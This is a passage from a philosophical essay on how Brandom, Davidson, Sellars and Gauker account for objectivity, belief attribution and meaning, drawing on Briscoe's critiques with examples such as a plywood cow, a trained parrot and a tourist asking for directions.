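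A keeps track of B in the same way, and until she walks round the plywood she will think he is the one who is wrong. Everyone distinguishes what others believe from what is true, but people disagree about which beliefs are true. According to Brandom, they share "the structure, not the content" of this distinction. This improves on Kripke's communal standard because it lets a visitor attribute a false belief to a whole village that takes the plywood for a cow.

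Brandom's account also fills a gap in Davidson's story, in which B has only had an expectation broken when he finds a board. Davidson said that language was needed at this point, and Brandom explains what it contributes. For Brandom, A's remark commits her to something that B's remark rules out, so they disagree and don't just make different noises.

### What Brandom takes from Davidson

Brandom discusses Davidson's argument in *Making It Explicit* while arguing that "only communities, not individuals" have original intentionality, meaning thoughts and words whose content doesn't depend on an outsider's interpretation. Briscoe reports that Brandom thinks Davidson provides the form of an argument but that it still needs an account of content, of what makes a claim objectively correct, and of how people recognize this in practice.

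Briscoe thinks the two philosophers share the premise that nobody can have the concept of objectivity without communicating with someone else. Brandom defends it in chapter 8 of his book, using his account of how people keep track of each other's claims.

Brandom, however, gives the other person a different role. In Davidson's triangle, B's reaction to the cow helps to pick out the cow as the cause of A's reaction. Brandom explains the physicist's case without mentioning anyone else's reaction to the particle. He agrees with Davidson that a bare response goes with a whole chain of causes, but his account seems to imply that a second parrot squawking "red" at the same moment would not help to locate the cause, whereas Davidson thought it would.

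So Brandom reaches Davidson's social conclusion by a different argument, which weakens one of Davidson's reasons for it. Davidson argued that a solitary creature's reactions can't settle what it is reacting to. If inference can settle this, the creature needs to be able to reason, and we would need a separate argument to show that it also needs other creatures.

### Does reasoning take two people?

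Brandom starts from how we treat children. If a two-year-old says "The house is on fire", we don't take him to be telling us that it is. If a five-year-old says it, we may ask her how she knows and what she thinks we should do. Brandom says that other people decide how much a child must understand before her words count as a claim, much as the law sets the age at which a signature on a loan becomes binding. Some seventeen-year-olds understand what they would be signing better than some twenty-two-year-olds do, but it isn't a mistake for the law to bind only the older group.

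I think the comparison counts against him. Nobody can owe a bank money without a bank, but the seventeen-year-old can work out what thirty years of payments would be like even if nobody will lend to her. Similarly, a woman who had always lived alone would have nobody to hold her responsible for saying "That's a cow", but it doesn't follow that she couldn't know what to expect if there was a cow.

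Briscoe argues that a person can also do Brandom's kind of bookkeeping on herself. If she once believed that a mysterious stranger had stolen some silver candlesticks, and has since learned that he was an innocent detective in disguise, she can attribute to her earlier self a belief that she now rejects. In another example, a man working in a library thinks that his dog can wait for its walk. He remembers what he has found on the carpet before, recognizes his thought as wishful and hurries home. Briscoe says that Brandom gives no reason to think people can do this only because they first learned to do it with others.

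Brandom might borrow Verheggen's argument that someone on her own always has the last word, but the man in the library doesn't have the last word about the carpet. Briscoe adds that when we interpret people as rational, we already assume that they can distinguish believing something from its being true. If so, interpreters rely on a distinction that speakers draw for themselves.

Briscoe's case is strongest for adults who already think. His examples don't show that a creature could acquire the distinction alone, because the people in them have spent their lives among others. Still, Brandom claims that the distinction makes sense only between people, and one person's change of mind seems to be a clear case of it.

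### Does inference presuppose content?

Brandom explains what "cow" and "animal" mean partly by the inference from "That's a cow" to "That's an animal". It may seem more natural to explain the inference by what the words mean, but then we can't use the inference to explain their meaning. Brandom begins with a practical skill, which a child can have before she can put any rule into words. She learns that after "green" it is all right to say "coloured" but not "red".

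Brandom says that this training also consists in acquiring reliable responses, except that the child now responds to utterances with utterances. But someone could train a very gifted parrot in the same way, so that it said "coloured" after "red" and protested when it heard "green". If one trained response means nothing to the parrot, we need an explanation of why a thousand connected responses would mean something to a child.

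Brandom answers that people must also treat the child's utterances as commitments. Briscoe objects that only a creature with beliefs and intentions can have commitments. Nobody could hold the farmer's automatic gate to a commitment. So if Brandom describes people as taking on commitments, he has already assumed that they have thoughts.

Davidson could accept such a circle because he denied that anyone could explain thought without presupposing it. Brandom can't accept it as easily, because in the preface to *Making It Explicit* he undertakes to describe what speakers do in terms of what they ought to do and are permitted to do, without first saying what they mean or think. If Briscoe is right, there is no such intermediate kind of description between describing noises and describing thoughts.

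### Gauker on ordinary conversation

Gauker, who studied with both Davidson and Sellars, thinks that neither of them explained how people use language to cooperate. Sellars held that three kinds of rule-governed steps give words their meaning: from seeing something to saying something, from one statement to another, and from saying something to acting. Gauker finds two problems in this theory. He finds it hard to think of enough rules. We may infer "It's an animal" from "It's a dog", but we may infer the same from "It's a cat". A friendly, furry animal that yelps may be a dog, but it might also be a fox. There also can't be a rule that lets us say "That's a dog" whenever we look at a dog in sunlight, since the dog might look like a sheep and we might only glimpse it.

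The rows of the table have the same problem. Suppose the woman believes that every cow has horns, and takes back "That's a cow" when she finds that the animal has none. Her retraction may reflect what she believes about cows rather than what she means by "cow". Brandom allows that what follows from a claim depends on a person's other beliefs, so he needs to explain which of her inferences fix the content of her words, or how people who draw different inferences can still mean the same thing.

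Gauker's other problem would remain even if someone wrote out all the rules. Speakers of an imaginary language might sort dogs, horses and pigs correctly, but have rules that let them conclude only "How very nice!" from a report of any of these animals. They could follow the rules perfectly and the sorting would still be useless. So we also need to know why some rules help people get things done.

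Sellars's examples don't show the point of telling someone something, because their speakers are mostly talking to themselves. In one that Gauker remembers from class, Sellars arrives at a mailbox, slaps his forehead and says "I forgot to bring the letters!" to nobody. Telling a hungry companion that something is edible has an obvious point, but telling oneself usually doesn't. And if someone tells us that firewood is stacked beside a white boulder, no rule determines what we should do next.

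If Gauker reads Sellars correctly, Sellars gives Davidson little support. On that reading, a person can take the steps that give a word its content by herself, though others must have taught her the language. Brandom thinks Sellars regarded making a claim as a social status, but he admits Sellars doesn't say so explicitly in the 1956 essay.

Gauker thinks Davidson's account of conversation is wrong. On Davidson's view, pirates on a ship could each speak their own language and still get along, so long as each knew when the others' sentences were true. Gauker objects that people don't normally work out what others mean. When a tourist asks him the way to St Peter's church, he tells the tourist to turn left at the crucifix and go through the arch, without considering the tourist's intentions or the meanings of the words. Davidson protested that interpretation need not be conscious. Brandom,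 whose account does include dialogue, could say something similar about keeping track of commitments, which is supposed to be a skill and not a theory. But if Gauker is right about the tourist, people can communicate before they do anything as elaborate as Davidson or Brandom describes.

Gauker suggests that this basic communication depends on mental imagery, of the sort a person uses to work out which parts of a dismantled tap fit together. Hearing someone speak limits the images a listener then forms, and so affects what the listener does. These images don't classify anything, so an image of a dog doesn't represent it *as* a dog. Talk about meaning comes later, when people explain words to one another, and Gauker regards these explanations as proposals about how to use the words. On this view, there may have been no answer to whether the woman's "cow" covered plywood copies until someone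 proposed one.

That would make Davidson's demand for an account of content less pressing, but it leaves his question about error unanswered. If Gauker had forgotten where the church was, the tourist would have walked to the end of the street and found no crucifix. An account of how the directions guided the tourist doesn't yet explain why they would have been wrong.
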